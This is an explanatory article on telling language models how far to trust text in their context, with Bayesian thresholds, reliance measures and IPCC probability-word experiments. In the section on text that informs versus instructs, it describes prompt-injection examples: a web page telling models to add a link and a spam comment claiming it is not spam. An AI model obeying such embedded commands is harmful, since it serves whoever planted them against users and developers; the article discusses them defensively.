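# Communicating source uncertainty to language models

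## The problem: doubtful text in a model's context

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes after the text in its input. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing, and the model retains much of what that writing contained, such as the capitals of countries, the syntax of programming languages, and who held which office in a given year. The model's answer to a question depends both on this retained information and on the text in its input, which engineers call the context. Much of the context comes from people and programs other than the person asking, and some of it is wrong. Communicating source uncertainty means adding words or numbers to the context that indicate how much the model should rely on a particular piece of text in it.

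A strong or vague warning about doubtful text can lead a model to discard good information, and without any warning the model may repeat bad information as fact. *When Context Misleads* (2026), a paper on models that draw on search results, calls this a "source-trust problem". It argues against any fixed policy, because a model that always trusts the documents it receives will go wrong when they mislead, and one that always discounts them fails the user who wanted an answer from them.

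### How text reaches a model

A chat application assembles a list of messages from several sources and passes the whole list to the model each time it needs a reply. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, gives every message a role that records its origin. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person using it. The model's earlier replies stay in the list as assistant messages. Tool messages contain the output of programs, such as a web search or a calculation.

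Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, starts every conversation in its apps with a system prompt. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, this text provides up-to-date information, for instance about the company's current products, and encourages certain behaviour.

Documents often arrive through retrieval-augmented generation, in which the application searches a collection for passages that resemble the question and pastes the best matches in beside it. With tools, the model starts the process by writing a request. The application then runs the requested program, appends the result to the conversation as a new message, and calls the model again. This can happen many times before the user sees a reply. With stored memory, the application saves notes from earlier conversations and inserts them into later ones.

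Users see little of this. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a rule that did not appear in its published prompt. The reply listed other blocks of text that follow the core prompt, including memory notes, tools for past chats and guidelines for web search. A model's description of its own input is weak evidence on the details, but Anthropic confirms the general point. It publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, and chats with web search use other versions.

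Injected context is all text that a developer, tool, search system or user places in the input. Prior knowledge is the answer the model would give without that text. Papers usually call this parametric knowledge, after the model's parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a paper on models that write code, splits a prompt *x* into a context *c* and a query *q*, so that *x* = (*c*, *q*). The prior knowledge of a model *M* on that question is then *M*(*q*), its response to the query alone, and a conflict exists when *c* contradicts that response. An experimenter can therefore find the prior knowledge by deleting the context and asking again. In ordinary use, the model answers once, from the whole prompt, and a reader usually cannot tell which parts of the answer came from the context and which from training.

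### Why developers supply text they cannot vouch for

A model's training data ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff, and Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* warns that the model may lack information about anything later. Anthropic lists a cutoff of June 2026 for all four of its current models, so in early December their training data included nothing about the previous five months. A developer who wants answers about those months has to put the information into the context.

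The developer can seldom check the text before the model reads it. A search tool fetches pages in response to each question, and no person reads them first. Early news reports change within hours. A company's internal handbook contains pages that nobody has revised since the last reorganisation, and a memory note may say that a user lives in Leeds a year after the user moved away. Sometimes the text is accurate but is about another person with the same name.

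Leaving doubtful text out also has a drawback, because the model then falls back on prior knowledge that may be older and worse. Willison describes an earlier Claude model that had learned in training that Donald Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election, and would therefore deny that Trump was president. Anthropic added corrective language to the system prompt, then removed it for Claude 4.7, whose reliable knowledge extended to January 2026.

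### A news summary from after the cutoff

Suppose that a model's training data ends in May 2026, and a news site uses the model to answer readers' questions in late September. Each day, the site's developer inserts a summary into the model's context, which another program compiles from agency reports. Editors have checked a sample of past summaries and found nearly all the items correct. According to the 20 September summary, the transport minister, Anna Lind, resigned on 14 September after holding the office since 2019, and Peter Holm succeeded her (the names are invented). But many documents in the model's training data date Lind's appointment to 2022. A reader asks who the transport minister is and how long the last one served.

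One possible answer is: "Anna Lind is the transport minister. I cannot confirm reports that she has resigned." This caution is misplaced, because a model with training data up to May would have no record of a September resignation whether or not it happened. The missing record is therefore not evidence against the resignation. The summary is the only evidence about it, and the summary is usually right. The answer shows neglect, which means giving a source less weight than its reliability warrants.

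Another is: "Peter Holm is the transport minister. Anna Lind served for seven years, from 2019." The part about Holm is reasonable, though it would be better with a date. The part about Lind repeats one of the summary's errors despite well-documented prior knowledge to the contrary. This is deference, which means giving a source more weight than its reliability warrants.

A good answer might be: "Peter Holm, according to a news summary of 20 September. He replaced Anna Lind, who resigned on the 14th. Lind took office in 2022 and so served about four years; the summary gives 2019, which looks like a mistake." This answer accepts the summary's report of the resignation but disagrees with its date for Lind taking office. The summary may be just as reliable about 2019 as about September, but the model has a great deal of its own evidence against the 2019 date and none against the resignation.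 How much the model should rely on a source depends on how likely the source is to be right compared with the model, and probability theory can make that comparison exact.

If the agency report later proved false and Holm had never taken office, the well-judged answer would have been wrong and the neglectful one right by luck. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that a change of answer should be judged by the support available when the model made it, since the model has no access to the truth itself. Neglect and deference are therefore errors in weighing evidence, and a single wrong answer does not establish either.

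If every document in a test is misleading, a model can get a perfect score by ignoring them all. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) therefore includes a condition with correct context, where discounting the context counts as an error.

This assumes that the reader wants to know about the minister. If the reader had asked for a shortened version of the summary, 2019 would have been the faithful figure to report, perhaps with a note. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) distinguishes tasks by the knowledge they require. Copying a sentence out of a passage requires almost none. Some questions call for only what the passage contains, others for only what the model learned in training, with the passage as a distraction, and others for both views and an explanation of how they disagree. How much weight a document deserves depends partly on which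 of these tasks the user has set.

### What a warning can be about

The developer notices the error about 2019 and adds the line "This may be inaccurate" above the summary. The line is true, but it fits at least four different worries.

The developer may doubt a particular claim, here the year of Lind's appointment, or the source, here the program that compiles the summaries, judged on its record over hundreds of items. These doubts are different, because a source with an excellent record still makes some errors and a poor one is often right. Intelligence agencies make a similar distinction between the likelihood of a judgement and their confidence in the basis for it. The summary may also be out of date. If Holm lasted only a week, it could have been correct on 20 September and wrong by the 27th. Or the text may be irrelevant, because the search system has returned an item about another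 country's transport minister.

Each problem calls for a different response. The model should leave a false claim out of its answer. It should give less weight to everything from an unreliable source and, where possible, check a second source. Old information is still good evidence about the date it comes from, so the model can report it with that date and look for something newer. The model should ignore irrelevant text but has no need to doubt it. Researchers also tend to treat these problems separately. For example, *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026), a paper on AI search, cites separate works on estimating source reliability, on outdated information and on irrelevant context.

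The model can't tell from "This may be inaccurate" which worry the developer has. If it reads the line as doubt about the resignation, it gives the neglectful answer, but if it reads the line as a warning that the summary is old, it might correctly name Holm and add the summary's date.

The line also doesn't indicate how much of the summary is wrong. A developer could honestly write it above a summary with one error in two hundred items or above one with a hundred. The model also cannot tell whether the doubt applies to every item or to one subordinate clause. Nor can it tell from the line whether its prior knowledge is more reliable than the summary. That knowledge may also be inaccurate, and it usually doesn't cover events after the cutoff. A warning about only one of the two sources pushes the model towards the other without comparing them.

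More exact wording can present past events as certain and limit the doubt to what may have happened since. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian documentation page that contains the model's English-language system prompt, includes a notice about real events after the model's cutoff. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two other models to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on 1 July. The notice says that Claude knows of these events "only from this notice" and tells it to confirm them plainly if a user asks. The notice also warns that "Things may have developed since this notice" and tells the model to search for newer information if it can, and otherwise to suggest Anthropic's website.

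### Hedges, stated reliability and precedence rules

Developers have three main devices for expressing doubt about injected context. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens commitment to a claim, as in "This summary may contain errors." Hedges are easy to write and require no data, which partly explains their popularity, but they have all the gaps just described. A verbal probability, a term such as "likely" that stands for a chance, is slightly more specific, though the writer and reader may have different chances in mind.

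Stated reliability gives the source's accuracy as a figure, as in "This source has been correct on 90% of previous questions." Shapira and colleagues use a template of this form, with a blank for the percentage. The model can use the figure to decide how much to doubt the source, provided that somebody has measured it. But the figure is an average, so it can hide differences between topics. The news site's summaries might be right 98% of the time about who holds an office and much less often about background dates. Where no figure exists, a developer can at least attach a source label, such as "according to a news agency", and leave the model to judge how reliable such a source is.

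A precedence rule states which source to follow when two disagree, and under what conditions: "For events after May 2026, follow the summary; for earlier events, follow what you learned in training." For the transport minister, this rule gives the correct answers, Holm and 2022, without requiring the model to estimate any probability. Instead, the developer must foresee the kinds of disagreement. The model would also repeat any mistake in the summary about September, since the rule gives it no reason to question recent items. A developer can combine the devices, for instance by adding a figure to this rule for how often recent items turn out to be wrong.

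### Text that informs and text that instructs

A precedence rule about facts is easy to confuse with a ranking of instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command", a framework for deciding which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. System messages outrank developer messages, which outrank user messages. Tool results and quoted text have no authority by default, so the model should treat any command inside them as information about the text. If a web page contains an instruction for language models to add a certain link to their replies, the model should leave the link out.

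Authority in this sense does not make a source accurate. A system message written in spring can name a minister who has since resigned, while a search result from this morning, which has no authority, names the right one. The model should still follow the system message on tone or permitted subjects, but rely on the search result for the minister's name. Someone with authority can also delegate it to a document, as when a programmer asks a coding assistant to add a feature and expects it to follow the instructions in the project's files. OpenAI recommends that developers describe each tool well enough for the model to judge how trustworthy the tool is.

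The origin of a warning therefore matters as well as its wording. In one of OpenAI's examples, a spam filter receives a comment that promotes a digital coin and contains a sentence telling language models that the comment is relevant and definitely not spam. The correct output is still that the comment is spam. A document's statement about its own reliability is just another claim in the document, but a developer's statement outside the quoted text can properly govern how the model uses that text.

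OpenAI advises developers to put outside material in a block marked as untrusted text, or failing that in a structured data format, so that its beginning and end are clear to the model. The "untrusted" label means that the model should not follow commands in the material. A developer who wraps the news summary in such a block must still state separately how much the model should rely on its claims about Peter Holm.

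## What appropriate reliance requires

Bayes' rule, which specifies how evidence should change a belief, gives an exact standard for relying on a doubtful source. It multiplies the probability of each possible answer before the evidence by the chance of that evidence if the answer were right, then rescales the results to add up to one.

### When to follow the source

Suppose a question has *k* possible answers, exactly one of which is right. The model uses its prior knowledge to assign probability *p* to its own answer, A, and divides the remaining 1 − *p* evenly among the other *k* − 1 options. A source then names a different answer, B. The source is right with probability *s*, and when it is wrong, it is equally likely to name any of the *k* − 1 wrong options.

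B therefore starts with a probability of (1 − *p*)/(*k* − 1). If B is right, the source names it with probability *s*. If A is right, the source has made an error, and the chance that this error lands on B is (1 − *s*)/(*k* − 1). Once the source has named B, the odds of B against A are:

[(1 − *p*)/(*k* − 1) × *s*] ÷ [*p* × (1 − *s*)/(*k* − 1)] = *s*(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*(1 − *s*)

The term *k* − 1 cancels, so the number of options doesn't matter. B is more probable than A when *s*(1 − *p*) > *p*(1 − *s*), which simplifies to *s* > *p*. The model should therefore follow the source if and only if the source is more likely to be right than the model's own answer. No third option can become more probable than A, because A was already at least as probable as each of the others and the source's answer counts equally against A and all of them.

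With *p* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.8, the products are 0.32 for B and 0.12 for A. The odds favour B by 8 to 3, so the model should switch. With *s* = 0.5, the products are 0.20 for B and 0.30 for A, so the model should keep A, though it has reason to be less sure. On a ten-option question, the probability of A falls from 60% to about 44%, and that of B rises from about 4% to 30%.

Suppose the news site's summaries are right 98% of the time about who holds an office and 80% of the time about background dates. A model with training data up to May might be 95% sure that Anna Lind is still transport minister in late September, since ministers seldom leave within any given four months. It should still accept the report about Peter Holm. But if it is 97% sure that Lind took office in 2022, it should keep that date.

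The threshold weights all errors equally. If wrongly announcing a resignation were three times as bad as missing one, the odds for the resignation would have to exceed 3 to 1, so 8 to 3 would not be enough.

### Relying more and relying better

A developer usually writes one warning for many items, so a policy should be judged by how it performs over many questions. Suppose a model and a source both answer 100 questions, 50 on familiar subjects and 50 on obscure ones. The model is right on 90% of the familiar questions and 30% of the obscure ones, and its confidence matches those rates. The source is right on 70% of each kind.

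| Policy | Familiar (of 50) | Obscure (of 50) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follow the source | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Always follow the source | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| Follow at random half the time | 40 | 25 | 65 |
| Follow only when *s* > *p* | 45 | 35 | 80 |

A model that follows the source on some share of the questions, chosen without regard to subject, will score between 60 and 70 on average. Wording that only changes how often the model follows the source moves its score within that range. To reach 80, the model must distinguish the questions where it should follow the source from those where it shouldn't. How often it follows the source is a poor measure of whether it does this, because a model that follows the source on exactly 50 questions scores 80 if they are the obscure ones and 50 if they are the familiar ones.

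An accuracy figure for a source can help a model decide when to rely on it, even though the figure is the same for every question, because the model's confidence varies. Suppose a source is 70% accurate, and the model is 90% confident in its own answers to half the questions and 30% confident in the rest. If the model compares these figures, it will correctly use its own answers for the first half and the source's for the second. The accuracy figure can be rough, since any value between 30% and 90% leads to the same choices. A warning such as "Treat this source with caution" doesn't give the model a figure to compare with its own confidence.

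*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023), a paper on people who take advice from AI systems, lists the information people can use to decide whether to follow that advice. If they know only past accuracy, the best they can do is always follow whichever party has been more accurate. Details of the case allow a better policy. Experienced photographers, for example, override a camera's automatic exposure in snow, where they know it errs. The content of the advice can also help if an adviser seldom raises a false alarm but often misses real cases. A developer could put both kinds of detail into the model's context, for instance by writing, "The summary seldom reports a resignation that did not happen, but its appointment dates are often wrong."

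In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2025), Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues consider an adviser that is right on seven of ten yes-or-no decisions. A person who follows seven recommendations and reverses three gets all ten decisions right if the three were wrong, but only four if they were right. If the person cannot tell good advice from bad, the expected accuracy is 58%. Even then, accuracy rises steadily as the person follows more of the advice, because the adviser is right more often than not. An experimenter who measured only accuracy could therefore mistake greater compliance for better judgement.

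Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, divide the shortfall from the best achievable score into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI's advice too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. They separate the two by calculating the score of an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI as often as the person did but chooses the best occasions. They applied this to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Participants followed the advice too often, but this lowered their scores only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting the wrong recommendations. The main estimate of the ideal score uses hindsight about each question, which inflates discrimination loss, but Guo and colleagues report the same conclusions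 from a more cautious estimate.

### How far a stated accuracy should move belief

The threshold determines which answer to give, but the model must also decide how confidently to give it. The odds that B is right are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. When the source names B, those odds multiply by (*k* − 1)*s*/(1 − *s*). On a ten-option question, the multiplier is 2.25 for a source with 20% accuracy, 9 for one with 50% and 81 for one with 90%. A model that gave B a 5% chance beforehand should move to about 11%, 32% or 81%. Shapira and colleagues used these three accuracies in their prompts and found that models follow the source more often as the stated accuracy rises.

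A source that is right 20% of the time on ten-option questions is still informative, because a random guess is right only 10% of the time. On a two-option question, accuracies of 20%, 50% and 90% multiply the odds of the source's answer by 0.25, 1 and 9, so 20% is evidence against that answer and 50% is no evidence at all. An accuracy figure is therefore of little use to a model without information about the kind of question it came from.

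Odds are more convenient than percentages here because the same evidence multiplies them by the same factor wherever they start. Moving from 95% to 99% multiplies the odds by about five, while moving from 50% to 55% multiplies them by only about 1.2. For this reason, *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) uses log odds to measure how far a model's expressed belief follows the user's.

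### Where the assumptions fail

The source in the 100-question example was equally good on both halves. In practice, sources often make more errors on hard questions. Suppose the source is right on all 50 familiar questions but only 20 of the obscure ones, which still averages 70%. A model that assumes 70% accuracy on every question keeps its own answers on the familiar half, getting 45 right, and takes the source's answers on the obscure half, getting 20 right. Its total is 65, but it would have gotten 70 by always following the source. With separate accuracy figures for the two subjects, the model could have seen that the source was better than it was on both.

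The same policy can also do worse than either the source or the model alone. If the model were right on 60% of the obscure questions instead of 30%, the policy would still score 65, while the source alone would score 70 and the model alone 75. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider advisers on yes-or-no questions who are calibrated, meaning that events to which they give an 80% probability happen 80% of the time. They prove that any fixed rule for combining such probabilities, unless it essentially always follows the same adviser, will in some settings do worse than the least accurate adviser. This can happen because a probability that is right on average may be far from right in the cases where another adviser disagrees.

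The theorem is about what a rule can guarantee, so it does not show that comparing probabilities usually fails. *ClashEval* (2024) reports better accuracy from simple methods based on the model's own probabilities. But Peng and colleagues conclude that a guarantee needs further conditions, such as independent errors or data on how the advisers' errors coincide. The one exception in their theorem is a rule under which one adviser decides by default and another overrules it only when certain. Some precedence rules have roughly this form.

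The derivation also assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to the source's. If an agency's mistake reached both the training data and the summary, the model and the summary may give the same wrong date, and their agreement is then weak evidence. The multipliers also shrink when errors concentrate on one tempting answer. At 90% accuracy, the multiplier of 81 assumes that a mistaken source is equally likely to pick any of nine wrong options. If all its mistakes fall on one tempting option, and it gives that option, the multiplier is only 9. The threshold depends less on these assumptions. When *p* and *s* measure accuracy on the same set of questions, always following the more accurate of the two scores higher than always following the other, however much their errors overlap.

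Poor calibration affects the threshold. A model that reports 90% confidence but is right only 60% of the time will reject a source that is right 80% of the time, even though deferring to it would make the model more accurate. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change...*, measured the confidence of Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, by the probabilities it assigned to the answer options. They had to divide the raw scores behind those probabilities by 3.3 to align the model's confidence with its accuracy. Even after that correction, the model overreacted to opposing advice, changing its confidence on average 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule warrants. Shapira and colleagues therefore treat the rule as a standard for judging updates and not as a description of how models make them. They add that in ordinary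 conversation, people usually don't know the model's initial confidence or how informative the source is.

### What a fair test measures

A fair test reports the adoption rate separately for trials where the source is right and trials where it is wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a paper on human users, does this for cases where either the person's first answer or the advice is right, but not both. Perfect reliance in these cases means that the person always switches when the advice is right and never switches when it is wrong.

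Signal detection theory converts the two adoption rates into one measure of discrimination and another of overall willingness. Let *H* be the adoption rate when the source is right and *FA* the rate when it is wrong, and let *z* convert a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to when models should act, gives the formulas:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*)  and  *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*FA*)]

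A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and a higher *c* means more reluctance. Suppose a model follows right sources 84% of the time and wrong ones 50% of the time. A developer adds the warning "This may be inaccurate", and the rates fall to 50% and 16%. The model now repeats about a third as many errors, but only because it has become more reluctant to follow sources in general. Its *c* has risen from −0.5 to 0.5, while its *d′* is still about 1, so it is no better at telling good information from bad. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same formulas to refusals and finds that system prompts changed how readily models refused more than how well they separated unsafe requests from safe ones.

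Overall scores can also hide how well people tell correct advice from incorrect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one format of advice and 3.8 with another. But explanations made no measurable difference to how often participants overrode wrong advice (40.0% of trials without explanations, 37.7% with them). The paper warns against taking the overall gain as evidence that explanations helped people distinguish correct advice from incorrect.

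A test made up entirely of misleading sources can rank models in the wrong order. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained one version of Llama-3.1-70B only to resist persuasion and another to resist or accept it as appropriate. On a test of misinformation alone, the resist-only version adopted false claims 15% of the time and the balanced version 23%, against 61% for the original model. On a mixed test they built, in which half the dialogues challenge a right answer with a wrong one and half do the reverse, balanced training gave the best overall results, and the resist-only version rejected good corrections as well as bad ones.

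The score that Botas and colleagues propose also needs a companion test. They remove prompts that contain new evidence, so that any movement towards the user's opinion counts as deference. A model that never changed its answers, even when given new evidence, would therefore get zero, the best possible score.

The experimenter also needs to record the model's answer and confidence before the source appears, and must decide whether to leave that answer in the prompt. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. The questions must also include some where the model is more accurate than the source and some where it is less accurate. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study on spotting deceptive hotel reviews in which the AI was so much better than the participants that always following it was close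 to the best possible policy, which left almost no room for discrimination between good and bad advice to improve the score.

Finally, any stated reliability must match the source's actual accuracy in the test. If the prompt gives a source's accuracy as 90% but the source is wrong in every trial, a model that follows it may be weighing the evidence correctly. The stated-accuracy trials of Shapira and colleagues have this design, since the source always endorses a wrong answer. These trials can show that models respond to the stated accuracy, but a model that adopts the source's answer is not necessarily making a mistake.

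### Judging by support or by outcome

Fok and Weld distinguish two ways of grading reliance. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepted advice that turned out to be right or rejected advice that turned out to be wrong. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person followed whichever was expected to do better, the AI or their own judgment. Fok and Weld favour strategy grading, partly because identical decisions can receive opposite grades when they are graded by outcome. Suppose the AI recommends approving two loan applications that are the same in every recorded detail. If one borrower repays and the other defaults, outcome grading counts following the advice as appropriate for the first loan and inappropriate for the second.

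In the 100-question example, even the right policy, which scores 80, chooses a wrong answer over a right one about eight times if the model's errors are independent of the source's. On average, only the source is right on 3.5 of the familiar questions, and only the model is right on 4.5 of the obscure ones. Outcome grading counts these eight cases as reliance failures, although the model had no information that could have identified them.

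There is still a good case for judging by outcomes. Users want right answers, and a tester can check an answer against the facts, whereas *p* and *s* are estimates. A model with bad estimates could follow them faithfully, score perfectly on strategy and still mislead its users. Fok and Weld acknowledge that poor estimates can lower performance, and they prefer overall performance to either measure of reliance. They imagine two people who are 80% and 50% accurate alone. Both are advised by an AI that is right 10% of the time, and both can recognise when it is right. They use the advice almost perfectly, but one ends up 82% accurate and the other 55%. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of people advised by AI and found no consensus on how to measure appropriate reliance.

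For language models, the two standards conflict mainly on single answers. Across many questions with accurately labelled sources, the policy that weighs the available support correctly also has the highest expected score, so accuracy on a large, mixed test is a fair way to compare two wordings of a warning.

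## Climate assessment: experiments on how people read calibrated terms

Bayes' rule only helps a reader who knows what probability the writer had in mind. If the writer expresses it as a word such as "likely", the reader has to guess. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses research on climate change, tries to prevent this by assigning fixed numerical meanings to a short list of words. Psychologists have used sentences from its reports to test whether readers interpret the words as the IPCC defines them.

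### The two IPCC scales

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the scheme for calibrated terms. IPCC authors use its likelihood scale when they can estimate a probability from statistics, models or expert judgement.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
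| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely". In ordinary conversation, a speaker who says only "likely" seems to mean that "very likely" does not apply. When authors have enough information, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that they give a range such as 90–95%, or the full distribution, instead of a term.

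The confidence scale rates the basis for a finding. Authors grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then use these two grades to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. They have no formula for this step, but more evidence and more agreement should raise the level. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report those two grades without a confidence level. For the news summary, a likelihood would describe the chance that Peter Holm is still minister, while a confidence level would describe how good the reports behind that estimate are and whether they agree.

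This scheme does not treat confidence as a probability. The guidance for the previous assessment attached numbers to the confidence levels, and the 2010 note removed them. Authors are also not allowed to write "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. A line such as "This may be inaccurate" doesn't distinguish between roughly even odds and not knowing.

The scheme appears to be unchanged for the seventh assessment, now under way. Janzwood (2020) pointed out in *Confident, likely, or both* that the IPCC had not updated it since 2010, despite criticism that authors applied it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales were unclear. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a February workshop paper that the Panel has not endorsed, still cites the 2010 note for confidence statements. The guidance could still change before the reports appear. The IPCC (2026) invited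 experts in July to review the first draft of the physical science volume. Carbon Brief reported in *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) that governments had not agreed a publication timeline by early December.

### The Illinois experiment

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) reports an experiment with 223 people from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. Each person read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, a few of them reworded, with the probability term highlighted. For each sentence, they used a slider to give the probability they thought the IPCC authors intended, then the lowest and highest values those authors could have meant.

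One group saw only the sentences. A second group also saw the IPCC's table of definitions and could reopen it at any time. A third group saw the official numerical range next to the term in every sentence, and a fourth saw a narrower range within it.

Readers interpreted the terms as closer to 50% than their official definitions. In the two groups without numbers in the sentence, the median reading of "very likely" was 86%, below the official minimum of 90%. For one sentence about past temperatures, a quarter of readers put "very likely" below 70%. The median for "very unlikely", which officially means less than 10%, was 33%, the same as for "unlikely". With numbers in the sentence, the medians moved further from 50%, to 90% for "very likely", 24% for "unlikely" and 17% for "very unlikely".

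Access to the table helped only a little. Budescu and colleagues checked whether a person's whole range for a term, from lowest value to highest, fell inside the official one. For the four main terms, 6% of ranges did so without the table and 13.5% with it. Best estimates are an easier test, but 53% of them still fell outside the official range in the two groups without numbers in the sentence, and 41% did in the two groups with them.

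The results for low probabilities are harder to interpret. The researchers rewrote four sentences so that each term would have three, and some of the rewritten sentences contained double negatives, such as "unlikely that there has not been significant anthropogenic warming". The confusing grammar could have raised the readings of "unlikely". But it can't explain the readings of "very likely", and Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

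### The study in 24 countries

Budescu and others then ran a larger comparison with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages, which produced almost 11,000 valid responses. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that the researchers randomly assigned participants to read eight IPCC sentences with either the IPCC's translation table or the numerical range beside each term. In every sample, readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Most put "very likely" at around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works.

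The shares of estimates that matched the official ranges were:

| Term | Words, with a separate table | Numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |

The columns average 27% and 40%, the overall figures in a 2014 news report on the study by Verma, Howgego and Padma. Including numbers in the sentence helped most with the two extreme terms, nearly doubling the share of correct readings. It also made the meanings of the terms more similar across languages.

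The extreme terms score worse partly because their ranges are narrower. "Very likely" covers ten percentage points and "likely" covers 34, so a reading error of the same size more often falls outside the range for "very likely". This does not affect the comparison between the two columns.

Even when the sentence included the range, six in ten readings fell outside it. Budescu suggested to Verma and colleagues that people's own views about climate may have influenced their estimates, although the instructions stressed that the question was not about their opinions. If so, misunderstanding of the words explains only part of the gap. Someone who reads "more than 90%" in a source they only half trust might come to believe 75%, which could well be the correct update under Bayes' rule, and then report 75% as what the authors meant.

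Budescu also recommends changing the definitions. He and other colleagues derived new ranges from how US participants said they used the four phrases in daily life, then applied them to the answers from Australia and Britain. About 40% of the answers fell within the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. The answers were the same in both cases, so the gain comes entirely from changing the definitions. Adopting the new ranges would bring the official meanings closer to ordinary usage, but it would also make "very likely" a weaker claim than it is now.

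### Why a table helps less than numbers in the sentence

The IPCC defined its terms in a footnote to its summary for policymakers and in a box in the longer technical report, according to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). Readers have to find the definitions, remember them, and apply them to words that already have looser everyday meanings. Budescu and colleagues had predicted that adding numbers to the sentence would work better because it repeats the definition every time a term is used. It also suits both readers who prefer numbers and those who prefer words. The experiments support the prediction, but they don't show how much of the difference comes from forgetting, effort or habit.

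A range in the sentence can also be more specific than a table, which has to give a word one meaning everywhere. When the sentence gave readers in Illinois a narrower range for "very likely", the gap between their own lowest and highest values averaged 11 percentage points, compared with 23 for the official range. Budescu and colleagues therefore suggest writing "likely (66%–85%)" for one finding and "likely (80%–90%)" for another when the evidence allows it.

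A developer who defines "likely" once at the top of a long prompt is using the table format. The developer could instead put the figure beside each item. In the news summary, "98% of reports of this kind are correct" would go next to the resignation, and "80% of dates of this kind are correct" would go next to the year Lind took office.

### Direction: "unlikely" and "a small probability"

Two phrases can convey the same probability but affect readers differently. "Flooding is unlikely" and "there is a small probability of flooding" might both mean 15%, but the first draws attention to reasons why the flood won't happen and the second to reasons why it might. Psychologists call this the direction of a phrase, which is negative for "unlikely" and positive for "a small probability".

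Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, tested the effects of direction in eight preregistered experiments with 4,150 participants. In one experiment, 481 UK residents read forecasts with either "it is unlikely" or "there is a small possibility". On average, they estimated the probability at 24% for "unlikely" and 19% for "a small possibility". They also chose a reason to complete a sentence about a possible flood. When the sentence used "unlikely", 97% chose a reason why the flood would not happen, such as the area being far from the river, compared with 20% when it used "a small possibility".

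The same participants imagined a televised discussion in which a climate scientist used one of the phrases about a rise in temperature. Of those who read "unlikely", 48% thought the scientist disagreed with the other scientists, compared with 22% for "a small possibility". Perceived probability cannot explain this gap, because participants took "unlikely" to mean a slightly higher chance than "a small possibility".

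In another experiment, 802 people estimated how many climate scientists out of 100 would agree with an IPCC statement about global warming reaching 3 °C. The average estimate was 42 when the IPCC called this "unlikely", 59 when it gave "a small probability", and 62 when it gave a "10–33% probability". People therefore responded to the number much as they did to the positive phrase. When the IPCC instead said that warming was likely not to reach 3 °C, the average was 40. No version combined "unlikely" with a number, so the experiment doesn't show whether that format, which Budescu recommends, would remove the effect of the negative word.

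Juanchich and colleagues explain the effect by how people use these phrases in conversation, where they often choose negative ones to contradict somebody who sounds too sure. In an earlier study that they cite, people tended to describe a 30% chance as "unlikely" after an estimate of 50%, but as "a chance" after an estimate of 10%. A reader who sees "unlikely" may therefore infer that the speaker is rejecting somebody's higher estimate. The reader's expectations also matter. In an experiment with 873 people, "unlikely" lowered perceived consensus about a temperature rise that participants already expected, but had no significant effect when the forecast warming exceeded their expectations.

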